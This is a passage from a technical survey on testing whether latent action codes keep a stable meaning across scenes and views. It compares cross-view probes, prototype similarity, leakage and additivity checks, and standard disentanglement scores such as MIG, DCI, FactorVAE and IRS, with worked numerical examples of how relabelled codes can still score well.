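The method also averages the clip's latent actions into z̄, and a small trainable network h maps z̄ into the same feature space. An extra loss, 1 − cos(h(z̄), τ), is lowest when h(z̄) and τ point in the same direction. Because h doesn't take the scene as input, it can't undo a relabelling that varies between scenes. If moving forward changes the features in the same direction in every scene, reversing the codes in one scene raises the loss.

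Video features can reflect the recording more than the action. Using a later version of the same encoder, Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do* that two clips from one recording lie closer together than two clips of the same action from different recordings. Matching codes directly to such features could tie the codes to the filming location. Subtracting one frame's features from another's removes whatever stays constant in the recording, though the remaining change may still differ between places.

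The terms in the sum for τ cancel except for the first and last frames. If the camera moves forward and returns within the clip, which lasts about a second, the net change is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. The loss also constrains only the average of the sixteen codes in a clip, so the individual movements have to be learned from the prediction error.

### A probe trained in one view and scored in another

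Jiang and colleagues trained their latent action model on unlabelled videos of rendered 3D scenes and city walks. They tested it on game-engine recordings with a known command for every frame. Four of the eight commands are for moving (forward, back, left, right) and four are for looking (up, down, left, right). One set of recordings is in first person and the other is in third person, and the two sets have different scenes and camera set-ups.

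They trained a linear probe to predict the command from the code in one view, then applied it unchanged to the other. The score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the eight commands. Each F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that command that are correct with the share of the command's occurrences that the probe identifies. Random guessing would score about 0.125 if all commands were equally common. The comparison model, AdaWorld, is an earlier latent action model without the alignment loss.

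| Probe trained on | Probe scored on | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | First person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First person | Third person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third person | Third person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third person | First person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Olaf-World scores higher in every row, and its cross-view scores of 0.59 and 0.63 are far above chance. But codes that predict the command better within each view also tend to score higher across views. Comparing two probes on the same recordings isolates the effect of changing the view. On third-person recordings, AdaWorld scores 0.48 with either probe, while Olaf-World falls from 0.83 with the third-person probe to 0.63 with the first-person one. On first-person recordings, switching from the first-person probe to the third-person one lowers AdaWorld's score by 0.10 and Olaf-World's by 0.22. Olaf-World's codes contain much more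 information about the command in each view, but some of the extra information doesn't transfer to the other view.

AdaWorld's smaller losses don't prove that its codes are more stable. Each view contains many scenes, and one probe is used for all of them, so codes whose meaning changed from scene to scene would already score badly within a view. AdaWorld's scores of 0.48 and 0.60 could mean that its codes change meaning in this way, or that they contain little information about the command. Training a separate probe for each scene would distinguish the two explanations, because the scores would then be high only in the first case.

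Two further experiments support aligning codes with changes. When Jiang and colleagues aligned the codes with the features instead of their differences, the cross-view scores fell from 0.63 to 0.53 and from 0.59 to 0.48. They also compared reference encoders in shorter training runs. With V-JEPA 2, a probe trained to read commands in first person scored 0.70 in first person and 0.30 in third person. With VideoMAEv2, another video encoder, the scores were 0.66 and 0.47. The codes were therefore much less consistent between views with V-JEPA 2, although commands were slightly easier to read within a view.

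### Comparing average codes

A cross-view score can also be lower because every third-person code is shifted by the same amount, which leaves the probe's boundaries in the wrong place even though the commands keep their arrangement. Comparing average codes is more direct. The tester averages all the codes for one command in one view to get a prototype, then calculates the cosine similarity between each first-person prototype and each third-person one. With eight commands, this gives an 8-by-8 table whose diagonal values should be the highest if the codes agree.

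Jiang and colleagues published these similarities as a heatmap. For AdaWorld, nearly all pairs are similar. For Olaf-World, matching commands are similar and most other pairs have similarities close to zero or negative, with some confusion between looking left and looking right.

All the prototypes may be highly similar because the codes share a large constant part, even if the codes distinguish different commands. Suppose the prototype for "forward" is (10, 1) and the one for "back" is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, although the second number distinguishes them perfectly. Subtracting the overall mean turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. *Olaf-World* scales the prototypes to the same length but doesn't mention subtracting a mean. Testers who subtract one should use the same mean for both views, because separate means would hide a shift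 between the views that matters when someone reuses a code.

Prototypes can also hide relabelling. Suppose all scenes are equally common, and the code for "forward" is z in nine tenths of them and −z in the rest. The average is 0.9z − 0.1z = 0.8z, and its cosine similarity to z is still 1 because cosine similarity ignores length. Calculating a prototype for each scene, instead of one for each view, would reveal the reversed scenes.

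### Fixed groups and nearest neighbours

In *OpenNWM*, Nie, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether names given to codes on some datasets are still correct on others. Their model predicts what a moving robot will see. They sorted the codes from three navigation datasets into eight groups and named each group after the most common of six motions in it, such as forward or backward-left. They then applied the same groups and names to two datasets that the latent action model had not been trained on. This is similar to labeling a code once and relying on the label afterwards.

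The study compared models trained to predict the next image, features of the next image, the recorded motion, or both the image and the motion. Training on both scored highest on four of the five datasets. Training on motion alone worked well on the first three datasets but less well on the new ones, and training on images alone transferred worse than training on both. For the best model, a quarter of the examples in each training batch had recorded motions, so the result doesn't show that unlabelled video is enough to give codes the same meaning across scenes.

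The score in this test is recall averaged over the six motions, where recall is the share of a motion's examples that land in a group with the right name. This score can be high even when a group's name is wrong for most of its members. Suppose a new dataset has 1,000 forward motions and 10 backward-left ones, and the group named "backward-left" receives all 10 backward-left motions and 50 forward ones. Recall is 100% for backward-left and 95% for forward, yet the group's name is right for only 10 of its 60 members. Someone who uses the code to control a robot needs to know how often each group's name is right.

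In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) looked at nearest neighbours instead of fixed groups. They took one transition, found others with the closest codes, and inspected their frames. In robot-arm videos, CLAW's neighbours showed similar arm movements with different objects, while other methods mixed the movement with properties of the scene. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, one query showed the player chopping a tree. CLAW returned only chopping, while AdaWorld also returned several transitions in which the player did nothing.

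A score, such as the share of neighbours with the same command as the query, would be more convincing than these examples. It should leave out neighbours from the query's own recording, because successive frames often show the same movement in the same place. If they were included, even a code that recorded only the place would retrieve many correct commands.

CLAW's game-playing results indirectly measure whether codes keep their meaning in new scenes. A policy trained on expert videos without commands predicts a code from the screen. The system then finds the closest code in 20 annotated recordings and carries out the command attached to it. Over 200 random worlds, this agent collected wood in 86% of attempts, compared with 43.5% for AdaWorld and 25% for random play. The look-up can only work if codes mean roughly the same thing in new worlds as in the annotated recordings, but a method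 may also score higher because its codes are easier for a policy to learn.

### Moving codes into a new scene

Probes, prototypes and neighbours examine the encoder. To test the generator, researchers extract a sequence of codes from one clip and generate a video from those codes and a first frame from another scene. The video should repeat the clip's movement while keeping the other scene's appearance. In the four comparisons that Jiang and colleagues published, Olaf-World did this better than AdaWorld, which sometimes lost the character or drifted into a generic movement.

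In some failed transfers, Olaf-World changed or removed an obstacle that the movement would have hit, which let the movement continue. In another, the source clip showed a new character entering the scene, but the transferred codes only made the background drift. Both events can cause similar relative motion on screen, so the code may have recorded that motion but not the new character.

A related experiment tests whether a single code for each command can control the camera across scenes. Each code starts as the average code for that command in labelled recordings. After further training on 50 labelled videos, the generator follows a fixed series of commands from 50 new starting images, including anime and oil paintings. Software reconstructs the camera's path from each generated video, and the error is the difference between that path and the intended one. Olaf-World's error was 0.0478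 for position and 1.22 for rotation, against 0.0482 and 1.71 for AdaWorld. A model that received the real commands instead of latent actions had errors of 0.0547 and 1.23. Olaf-World clearly beat AdaWorld only on rotation, where the model with real commands did just as well. The extra training changed both the codes and the generator, so these errors describe the adapted system rather than the original codes.

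Ayalew and colleagues measured transfer without this extra training. They formed 200 groups of eight transitions that share a command but come from different contexts. For each group, they took the code from transition j, applied it to the first frame of transition k, and measured the squared error M_jk against the true next frame. Their leakage score is

D_jk = (M_jk − M_jj) / (M_jk + M_jj),

averaged over all pairs with j ≠ k. A score of 0 means that the code works as well elsewhere as in its own context, and a score near 1 means that it works only there. If a code's error is three times as large in the new context, D is 0.5. Some frames are harder to predict than others, but this alone doesn't bias the average. If the error depended only on the target frame, D_jk and D_kj would be equal and opposite.

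Leakage is also close to 0 when the generator ignores the code, so a low score should be paired with a check that the generator uses it. Ayalew and colleagues measured, in decibels of image accuracy, how much better the prediction is with the right code than with a random one. In the table, LAPO and CoMo are two other latent action models, and Ninja is a platform game.

| Method | Crafter: gain from right code | Crafter: leakage | Ninja: gain from right code | Ninja: leakage |
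|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaWorld | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.23 |
| LAPO | 9.14 | 0.42 | 5.27 | 0.35 |
| CoMo | 7.43 | 0.44 | 7.32 | 0.86 |
| CLAW | 8.31 | 0.28 | 9.02 | 0.17 |

AdaWorld's near-perfect leakage score on Crafter means little because its generator hardly uses the code there. In Ninja, CLAW has both the largest gain and the lowest leakage, which is good evidence of transfer. Its leakage is much higher in Climber (0.51) and Jumper (0.48). Ayalew and colleagues describe CLAW's leakage as low, which seems generous for values that correspond to roughly three times the original error.

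CLAW reduces leakage by adding a second prediction path that receives the code without the first frame. Training pushes the encoder to make this path fail, so the code should lose details of the next frame, such as its background. But the method doesn't directly reward using the same code for the same action in every scene. If anything, changing what each code means from scene to scene would make the code alone less informative and the second path more likely to fail.

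### Do the codes add up?

Physical movement suggests another kind of check. Moving right and then up should have the same effect as moving diagonally. In the model AC-LAM, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI*, build this into the codes. Write z_ij for the code inferred from frames i and j, which need not be adjacent. Additivity requires

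z_ik = z_ij + z_jk

for any three frames in the same scene. Three other properties follow:

- Identity: setting j = i gives z_ii = 0, so no change has a code of zero.
- Inverse: setting k = i gives z_ji = −z_ij, so undoing a change reverses its code.
- Cycle consistency: the codes along any path back to the starting frame add up to zero.

Wei and colleagues measure additivity by dividing the average of ‖z_ik − z_ij − z_jk‖² by the average of ‖z_ij‖². Perfectly additive codes score 0, a code with the same nonzero value for every pair of frames scores 1, and independent random codes with a mean of zero score about 3. The ratio is undefined if every code is zero, and training directly on the difference in the numerator can lead to this useless solution. Wei and colleagues instead train the generator to predict frame k from frame i and the sum z_ij + z_jk. The resulting codes were more additive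 than those of three earlier models, as expected from training on this property.

Additivity catches some faults. If every code in a scene contained the same scene label b, the left side of the equation would contain b once and the right side twice, so b must be zero. It doesn't catch relabelling between scenes. Choose any frame 0 as a reference. Additivity and the inverse property give

z_ij = z_i0 + z_0j = z_0j − z_0i.

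Every code is then the difference between two positions on a map of the scene, and each scene can have its own map. Reversing the map in one scene reverses all its codes but leaves every sum correct. The codes could therefore pass all the checks even if the code for "forward" in one scene meant "back" in another.

The map doesn't have to describe movement either, since fading daylight adds up over time as distance does. Some real movements don't add up. A sum is the same in either order, but walking a metre and then turning right leaves a person in a different place from turning right and then walking a metre. Wei and colleagues therefore train on frames at most three seconds apart for robots and two for people, and leave out large rotations in the robot data.

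### The command and its effect

The tests that use recorded commands assume that a command should have the same code everywhere, but the same command can change the image differently in different views. On "look left", a first-person camera turns on the spot and the whole image slides right. A third-person camera usually swings around the character, who stays near the middle of the frame while the background moves. Olaf-World ties codes to visible changes, so its codes can reasonably differ between the two views. The probe and the prototype comparison count this difference as an error because the command is the same.

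Sometimes a command has no effect. Ayalew and colleagues examined about 34,000 transitions in Crafter. Of those with almost no visible change, about 22% had a command other than "do nothing", most often a movement blocked by an obstacle. The encoder receives two nearly identical frames in each case, so it has little basis for telling the commands apart. Conversely, when night falls while the player does nothing, the encoder records the change in light as if it were an action.

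Blocked movements also distort the leakage score. A code for "left" taken from an open field correctly predicts a step to the left, but beside a wall the true next frame shows no movement, so the error rises even though the code still means "left".

A tester can reduce these problems by removing blocked movements and by scoring the codes twice, once against the recorded commands and once against the measured motion of the camera or character. Attaching the codes to controller buttons requires the score against commands, and for that purpose "look left" should have the same code in both views, however differently the image moves. The score against measured motion matters more for predicting or editing a video.

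## How do the standard disentanglement scores work?

The latent-action tests compared a code with one recorded command. Image researchers can often compare a code with everything that varies, because they use synthetic datasets in which a program draws each image from a list of settings. One such dataset, dSprites, contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, or 737,280 images. Its factors of variation are shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A model trained on the images gives each one a code of perhaps ten numbers, called dimensions, and a disentanglement score measures how well the dimensions match the factors.

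*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives a strict definition based on the matrix of derivatives, which records how much each dimension changes when each factor changes slightly. A code is disentangled if every row and every column of this matrix has exactly one nonzero entry. When all factors vary smoothly, each dimension then depends on only one factor, so its meaning is stable. But a factor that jumps, such as the scene in a video, has no derivative. A code for forward motion could therefore reverse its sign from one scene to the next and still meet the definition within each scene.

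### A table and a summary

Most scores take two steps to compute. The tester first estimates a table with a row for each dimension of the code and a column for each factor. The entries can be mutual information, prediction accuracies, correlations or counts. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) calls the table a matrix of informativeness when the entries are mutual information. The tester then reduces the table to one number. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) treat the steps as separate choices and combine one score's table with another score's method of reducing it.

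The summaries measure up to three properties:

- One factor per dimension: each row has a single large entry.
- One dimension per factor: each column has a single large entry.
- Information: the code as a whole reveals the factors.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call these disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, independently developed almost the same list, calling the properties modularity, compactness and explicitness. They don't think a good code has to be compact. For example, an angle is easier to use as two numbers, its sine and cosine, because 359° and 1° are then close together.

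Completeness here concerns dimensions, not values as it did earlier. If values 3 and 4 of a discrete code both produce pairwise addition, the procedure is split across two values but still occupies one dimension.

For the addition task, the table's columns could be the procedure and the layout of the solution. The list of numbers is then part of everything else that varies. If the code is a single discrete variable, the table has one row, and its entry for the procedure is the pooled mutual information I(S;Z).

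### Holding one factor fixed

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced the BetaVAE score in *β-VAE*. It takes as input an encoder and a program that can generate an image from any chosen settings.

1. Pick one of the K factors at random, such as size.
2. Generate two images that have the same size but otherwise independent settings.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference in each dimension.
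4. Average these differences over L such pairs.
5. Repeat with other factors, and train a linear classifier to tell from the average differences which factor the pairs shared.

For dimension j, the classifier receives

d_j = (1/L) · Σ_l |z_j(first image of pair l) − z_j(second image of pair l)|.

The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one dimension encodes only size, its average difference is zero whenever the images share a size, so the classifier can easily identify size as the shared factor. Higgins and colleagues keep the classifier linear so that it can't do the disentangling itself.

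Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, replaced the trained classifier with a vote, partly because the classifier's settings affected the result and partly because it could reach 100% when the code had missed a factor. Their FactorVAE score works like this:

1. Fix factor k at one value and generate L images with everything else random.
2. Encode the images and divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole collection.
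3. Record the dimension j* with the smallest variance.
4. Repeat, and let V_jk be the number of times that dimension j had the smallest variance when factor k was fixed.
5. Assign each dimension to the factor with the most votes, C(j) = argmax_k V_jk.

The score is the share of batches in which C(j*) is the factor that was fixed. Kim and Mnih call it an error rate, but later papers report the accuracy. Kim and Mnih used batches of 100 images and 800 votes, and left out dimensions that carry no information. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) measures the accuracy on 800 new batches rather than on the batches that supplied the votes. For a discrete code, such as one with values A and B, Kim and Mnih replace the variance with half the share of pairs whose codes differ.

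Both scores hold a property fixed and check whether the code stays the same, so they test whether inputs with the same meaning get the same code. They don't rule out one code value having several meanings. For example, a code that uses one value for both sequential procedures can get a perfect FactorVAE score, because fixing the procedure always fixes the code.

The standard scores also tolerate a lot of relabelling. Suppose the codes for two procedures swap on a fifth of the lists. Two solutions that follow the same procedure on random lists then have different codes 32% of the time, compared with 50% in a balanced two-valued dimension that records something else. The procedure's dimension has a normalised variance of 0.64, compared with 1 for the unrelated dimension, and in a batch of 100 its variance is almost always the smallest. The FactorVAE score would still be about 100%, because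 it only requires that dimension's variance to be lower than the others.

*Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reverses the procedure by varying one factor, holding the others fixed, and finding the dimension with the largest variance. The paper reports that this agrees better with visual inspection. It's a worse test of stable meaning, because a relabelled code changes just as much as a stable one when the factor varies and the list stays the same.

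### Comparing dimensions: MIG and SAP

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. The tester needs codes for a set of examples and the value of every factor for each example. Let v_k be factor k and let j(k) be the dimension with the most information about it. Then

MIG = (1/K) · Σ_k [I(z_j(k); v_k) − max_{j≠j(k)} I(z_j; v_k)] / H(v_k).

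For each factor, the mutual information gap takes the two latent dimensions that have the most mutual information with the factor and divides the difference between their values by the factor's entropy. For discrete factors, the result lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value to penalize codes that mix factors within a dimension or duplicate a factor across dimensions. For example, if one dimension stored the sum of size and brightness and another stored their difference, both might be informative about size, and the gap would be small.

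MIG compares dimensions for one factor at a time, so it doesn't detect whether a dimension also encodes other factors. *FAVAE* (2019) points out that MIG can be large when a single dimension encodes every factor. For example, a code has a MIG of 1 if one four-valued dimension records both the procedure and the layout and the other dimension is empty.

The scores depend on how the tester estimates the information. Chen and colleagues used codes sampled from the encoder, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the encoder's average codes for 10,000 examples and sorted each dimension into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes MIG both ways and reports lower values for sampled codes, as expected, because sampling adds noise. Sampled codes are closer to what a VAE's generator receives in training. Having few examples also inflates the information estimates.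 With 20 bins, two equally likely procedures and only 200 solutions, a dimension unrelated to the procedure would appear to carry about 0.07 bits about it.

Kumar and colleagues proposed the Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score in 2018. It also uses a gap, but its table contains prediction scores. For each dimension j and factor k, the tester predicts the factor from that dimension alone and records the quality of the prediction, Q_jk. If Q_(1)k and Q_(2)k are the best two results for factor k,

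SAP = (1/K) · Σ_k [Q_(1)k − Q_(2)k].

For a continuous factor, Q is usually R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a simple classifier. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) uses a decision tree for categories, while Locatello and colleagues use a linear classifier.

SAP values are hard to compare between tasks. When Q is accuracy and there are two equally likely procedures, a classifier using a useless dimension is still right half of the time, so a perfect code scores only 0.5. With three, the maximum is 0.67. A linear classifier also treats a code as a position on a line, which makes little sense for unordered values such as A, B and C.

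### Comparing factors: DCI and modularity

To compute DCI, the tester trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code and records how much the prediction relies on each dimension. Eastwood and Williams used Lasso regression, which drives unneeded weights to zero, or random forests, which combine many decision trees. Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees. Let R_jk be the importance of dimension j for factor k. The disentanglement part of DCI turns each row into shares and measures how concentrated they are:

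P_jk = R_jk / Σ_m R_jm

D_j = 1 + Σ_k P_jk log_K P_jk

D = Σ_j ρ_j D_j.

The logarithm has base K, so D_j is 1 when a dimension matters for only one factor and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. The weight ρ_j is the dimension's share of the total importance in the table. Completeness applies the same calculation to each column, with the number of dimensions as the logarithm's base. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors.

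Low prediction error doesn't rule out relabelling. Suppose the labels for two procedures swap whenever the first number is odd, and another dimension of the code records whether it is odd. A tree can combine the two dimensions to predict the procedure with zero error, even though the labels alone give no information about it.

Ridgeway and Mozer define modularity from mutual information. Let m_jk be the information between dimension j and factor k, and let θ_j be the largest entry in row j. With N factors,

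δ_j = Σ m_jk² / [θ_j² (N − 1)],

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest entry. The modularity score is the average of 1 − δ_j over the dimensions. It is 1 if every dimension is informative about only one factor, and 0 if every dimension is equally informative about all of them.

Ridgeway and Mozer note that a modular code may still fail to represent some factors, so they also measure explicitness. They train a logistic regression to recognise each value of each factor from the whole code. The explicitness score is the average AUC, where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with that value above a random one without it.

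### One table, three results

The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between each of two dimensions and each of two factors. Each factor has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit.

| | Procedure | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

For MIG, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the procedure and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the layout. Both entropies are 1, so MIG is 0.6.

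DCI-style disentanglement divides each entry by its row total and subtracts the entropy of the resulting shares from 1. In dimension 1, the shares are 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Their entropy is 0.50 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. In dimension 2, the shares are 0.22 and 0.78 and the entropy is 0.76 bits, so the score is 0.24. Both rows add up to 0.9, so they have equal weight and the average is 0.37. This applies the DCI summary to the mutual information table, a combination Locatello and colleagues also use. Importances from a trained predictor could give a different score.

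Modularity, computed from the same rows, is 1 − 0.1²/0.8² = 0.98 for dimension 1 and 1 − 0.2²/0.7² = 0.92 for dimension 2, so the average is 0.95.

MIG gives 0.6 here and DCI disentanglement gives 0.37 because their formulas treat small entries differently. DCI uses entropy, which rises steeply as soon as a second share appears, so an 11% share halves dimension 1's score. MIG uses a gap, which shrinks only in proportion to the smaller entry. Modularity squares the ratio, so small entries hardly affect it. MIG also compares dimensions while DCI disentanglement compares factors, but this doesn't explain the difference. Taking the gaps along the rows instead gives 0.7 and 0.5, which still average 0.6. DCI completeness, which works down the columns, gives 0.28 and 0.46, which average 0.37.

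The scores also differ in how they treat weak codes. If every entry in the table were a tenth as large, MIG would fall to 0.06, while DCI disentanglement and modularity would stay at 0.37 and 0.95. A high DCI disentanglement or modularity score therefore doesn't show that the code carries much information about any factor.

### Matching dimensions and looking for the worst case

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is common in causal representation learning, which tries to recover the variables that cause the data. In the definition that Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis*, restate, the code must have as many dimensions as there are factors, N. The tester pairs each factor v_i with a different dimension π(i) and chooses the pairing that gives the highest average correlation:

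MCC = (1/N) · max_π Σ_i |Corr(v_i, z_π(i))|.

MCC uses Pearson correlation if the relationship should be linear and Spearman rank correlation otherwise. Yao and colleagues warn that MCC can be misleading when the factors influence one another.

MCC allows one pairing for the whole data set, and taking the absolute value allows one sign reversal per dimension. This is close to strong recovery, where the same renaming must work for every input. If the code for forward motion reverses its sign in a tenth of the scenes, its correlation with the motion falls from 1 to 0.8, assuming that forward and backward motion are equally common. The cosine similarity between average codes stayed at 1 in this case. But if the tester calculates MCC separately for each scene and averages the results, each scene can have its own pairing and signs. The reversals then no longer lower the score, which measures something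 closer to weak recovery.

Suter and colleagues introduced the interventional robustness score (IRS) in 2019. It measures how far the code can move when a factor stays fixed and something else changes. Locatello and colleagues describe the calculation, which for one dimension z, a fixed factor v_i and a changing factor v_j is

IRS = 1 − (1/M) · E_{v_i} [ max_{v_j} | E[z | do(v_i)] − E[z | do(v_i, v_j)] | ].

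Here do(v_i) means the tester sets factor i and leaves the other factors random, and do(v_i, v_j) means the tester sets both i and j. The normaliser M is the largest such change when no factor is held fixed. A score of 1 means varying v_j never changes the code.

IRS is sensitive to rare relabelling because it uses the maximum change. Suppose v_i is the procedure, v_j is the list, and the two codes are +1 and −1. If the codes are swapped on a tenth of the lists, the average code for left-to-right addition is 0.8. On a swapped list it is −1, a change of 1.8. M is 1 because the overall average is 0 and the code never goes beyond ±1, so the formula gives −0.8. Even one swapped list would make the score negative if the tester included it.

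IRS can also distinguish relabelling from random encoder errors. If the encoder assigns the wrong code to a random tenth of solutions, the average code for left-to-right addition is 0.8 on every list, so IRS is 1. As before, this requires several solutions for each list.

### What happens when the labels swap

For the BetaVAE, FactorVAE and IRS scores, the tester intervenes on the data by setting the factors and generating new examples. MIG, SAP, DCI, modularity and MCC can be computed from any labelled examples. This is convenient, but a code may then seem informative about a factor only because both depend on which examples were included.

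The table compares the scores on a code with two dimensions. The first holds a label for the procedure, and the label's two values swap meanings on some of the lists. The second always records the layout correctly. The procedure and layout each have two equally likely values and don't depend on the list or each other. The scores are for large samples, with DCI calculated from mutual information, SAP from accuracy, and IRS for the procedure alone.

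| Score | No lists swapped | A tenth swapped | Half swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MIG | 1 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| SAP | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modularity | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| MCC | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| IRS | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |

DCI disentanglement stays at 1 because relabelling makes the first dimension less informative about the procedure without making it informative about the layout. Modularity stays at 1 for the same reason until the first row contains only zeros, when its formula divides zero by zero. These two scores can show that a dimension doesn't mix several factors, but they provide no evidence that its values keep their meaning. BetaVAE stays at 1 because the classifier can recognise a fixed layout from the second dimension and attribute every other batch to the procedure.

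MIG, SAP and MCC do fall, since they measure how well one global correspondence fits all the data. But averaging over factors can hide the fall. If nine of a code's ten factors were perfect and the tenth, a procedure label, swapped on half of the lists, MIG would still be 0.9. A tester who cares about the procedure should report the procedure's own entry, which is 0.53 bits in the table's middle column.

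Every score in the table except IRS would be the same if the encoder mislabelled a random tenth of solutions instead of swapping the labels on a tenth of lists. A tester therefore can't use those scores to find the lists on which the meaning changes. IRS can help a little, because the tester can record which list produced the largest change.

Grouping the inputs, as with the pairs in a transfer test, is a more practical way to locate the problem. If the labels swap whenever the first number is odd, the procedure's entry is 0 bits for all lists together but 1 bit within each group, lists that start with an odd number and lists that start with an even one. The tester can then check which label goes with which procedure in each group. This works only if the tester thinks to group the lists by the feature that controls the swap.

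Relabelling aside, all eight scores have the same limitation as probes. They don't intervene on the code, so they would stay the same even if the code had no effect on the generator's output. The tester can use the same kinds of table to describe the generator by building them from solutions generated with randomly assigned codes. The entry for the procedure then measures how much the code controls the procedure, averaged over all lists.

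## When do disentanglement scores give the wrong answer?

Suppose a model uses left-to-right addition for half of its solutions and pairwise addition for the other half, whatever the list. An encoder gives each solution a code of two bits. The first bit records whether the list starts with an odd number, which is true of half the lists. The second is a label, A or B, whose meaning depends on the type of list:

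| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| First number even | Left to right | In pairs |
| First number odd | In pairs | Left to right |

The procedure is the exclusive-or of the two bits, so changing either bit changes the procedure and changing both leaves it the same. If you know only one bit, either the label or the type of list, both procedures are still equally likely. Both of the procedure's entries in the mutual information table are therefore 0, so its MIG is 0. But a decision tree can combine the two bits, so the code has perfect DCI informativeness.

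Informativeness is high here even though the label's meaning depends on the input. Someone who set the label to A to get left-to-right addition would get pairwise addition on half of the lists. Explicitness is a better indicator of this problem because it uses logistic regression, which can only add up the separate effects of the bits. The bits have no separate effects here, so the AUC for the procedure is 0.5, the chance level. A linear classifier failed in much the same way on Altabaa and Lafferty's multi-task code.

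DCI disentanglement depends on how the tester measures importance. To predict the procedure, a decision tree splits the examples on one bit and then on the other. The first split barely improves the prediction and the second makes it perfect, so the usual measure assigns nearly all the importance to whichever bit comes second. If the label comes second, it appears to matter only for the procedure, and the other bit appears to matter only for the type of list. All three DCI scores are then perfect, even though the label has no stable meaning. If the tester instead shuffles each bit and records the loss of accuracy, the two bits are equally important for the procedure and disentanglement falls to 0.31.

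The first bit always matches the list, so the tester can't tell from the encoder's codes whether the generator gets the type of list from that bit or from the list itself. If it uses the bit, the code "odd, A" produces pairwise addition on every list, and the two bits together have a stable meaning. If it uses the list, the same code produces left-to-right addition on even lists. To find out, the tester has to set "odd, A" on an even list.

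### Mixed codes that look separate

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on artificial codes of this kind in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They drew factors from known distributions and calculated the codes with fixed formulas instead of training a model, so any error came from the score itself. Some codes only rescaled each factor. Others mixed factors, dropped some, spread one factor over several dimensions or contained pure noise. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 examples and were repeated five times.

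One study focused on MCC, DCI disentanglement and R², with R² calculated from a regression on the whole code. Every score failed at least one test. MCC matters most in practice, since 25 of the 62 papers the study reviewed on causal representation learning and a related field used it.

MCC confuses factors that are easy to predict from each other with factors that the code has separated. Yao and colleagues had given a counterexample in 2025. Their code records the first of three factors correctly, but its other two dimensions are each a mixture of the second and third factors. They say that MCC reaches its maximum of 1 anyway. According to the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, MCC only approaches 1, as the correlation ρ between the mixed factors approaches 1. If each mixture contains one factor plus half of the other, the formula becomes

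MCC = (1/3) · [1 + 2(1 + ρ/2) / √(5/4 + ρ)].

The score is 0.93 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.993 when the correlation ρ is 0.9, although the code is the same in both cases. It rises because two factors that nearly always move together are hard to distinguish from their mixture. Even 0.93 seems high for a code that mixes two of its three factors.

DCI disentanglement was close to zero for mixed codes, even though they had kept all the information about the factors, so it hardly distinguished them from useless codes.

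### Examples in which properties go together

Correlated properties cause similar problems for strategy codes. Suppose 90% of the left-to-right solutions in a test set have spaces and 90% of the pairwise solutions don't. A code that records only the spacing then carries 0.53 bits of information about the procedure, as much as a procedure label that swaps its meaning on a tenth of the lists.

A perfect code, with one dimension for the procedure and one for the spacing, can score well below 1 because the two properties are correlated. Each dimension carries 1 bit about its own property and 0.53 bits about the other, so MIG is 0.47. DCI disentanglement is 0.07 when calculated from mutual information. It can stay close to 1 when calculated from a trained predictor's importances, because the predictor needs only the right dimension for each property.

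If a program writes the test solutions, the tester can make the procedure and spacing independent, but the attributes in real photographs are often correlated. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of autoencoder on CelebA, a set of face photographs with labels such as "Male" and "No Beard". The plain VAE had the highest DCI disentanglement, 0.099, while the other five, including four designed to separate factors, scored between 0.052 and 0.087. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the correlated attributes, because methods that push the dimensions towards independence conflict with the correlations in the data. That is plausible, but the correlations also affect the score itself, and all six values are very low, so the results provide little evidence about which model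 is best.

### T-MEX

R² also rises when factors are related. Yao and colleagues simulated a code meant to record only the first of three causally related factors. After proper training, it explained 99.8% of the variance in that factor, but also 75% and 80% of the variance in the other two, because the first factor helps to predict them. When they mixed the other two factors into the code, it explained only 54% and 66% of the variance in those factors, so its R² scores made it look better disentangled.

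Their alternative is the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX. It works as follows:

1. Write down which factors each part of the code should record.
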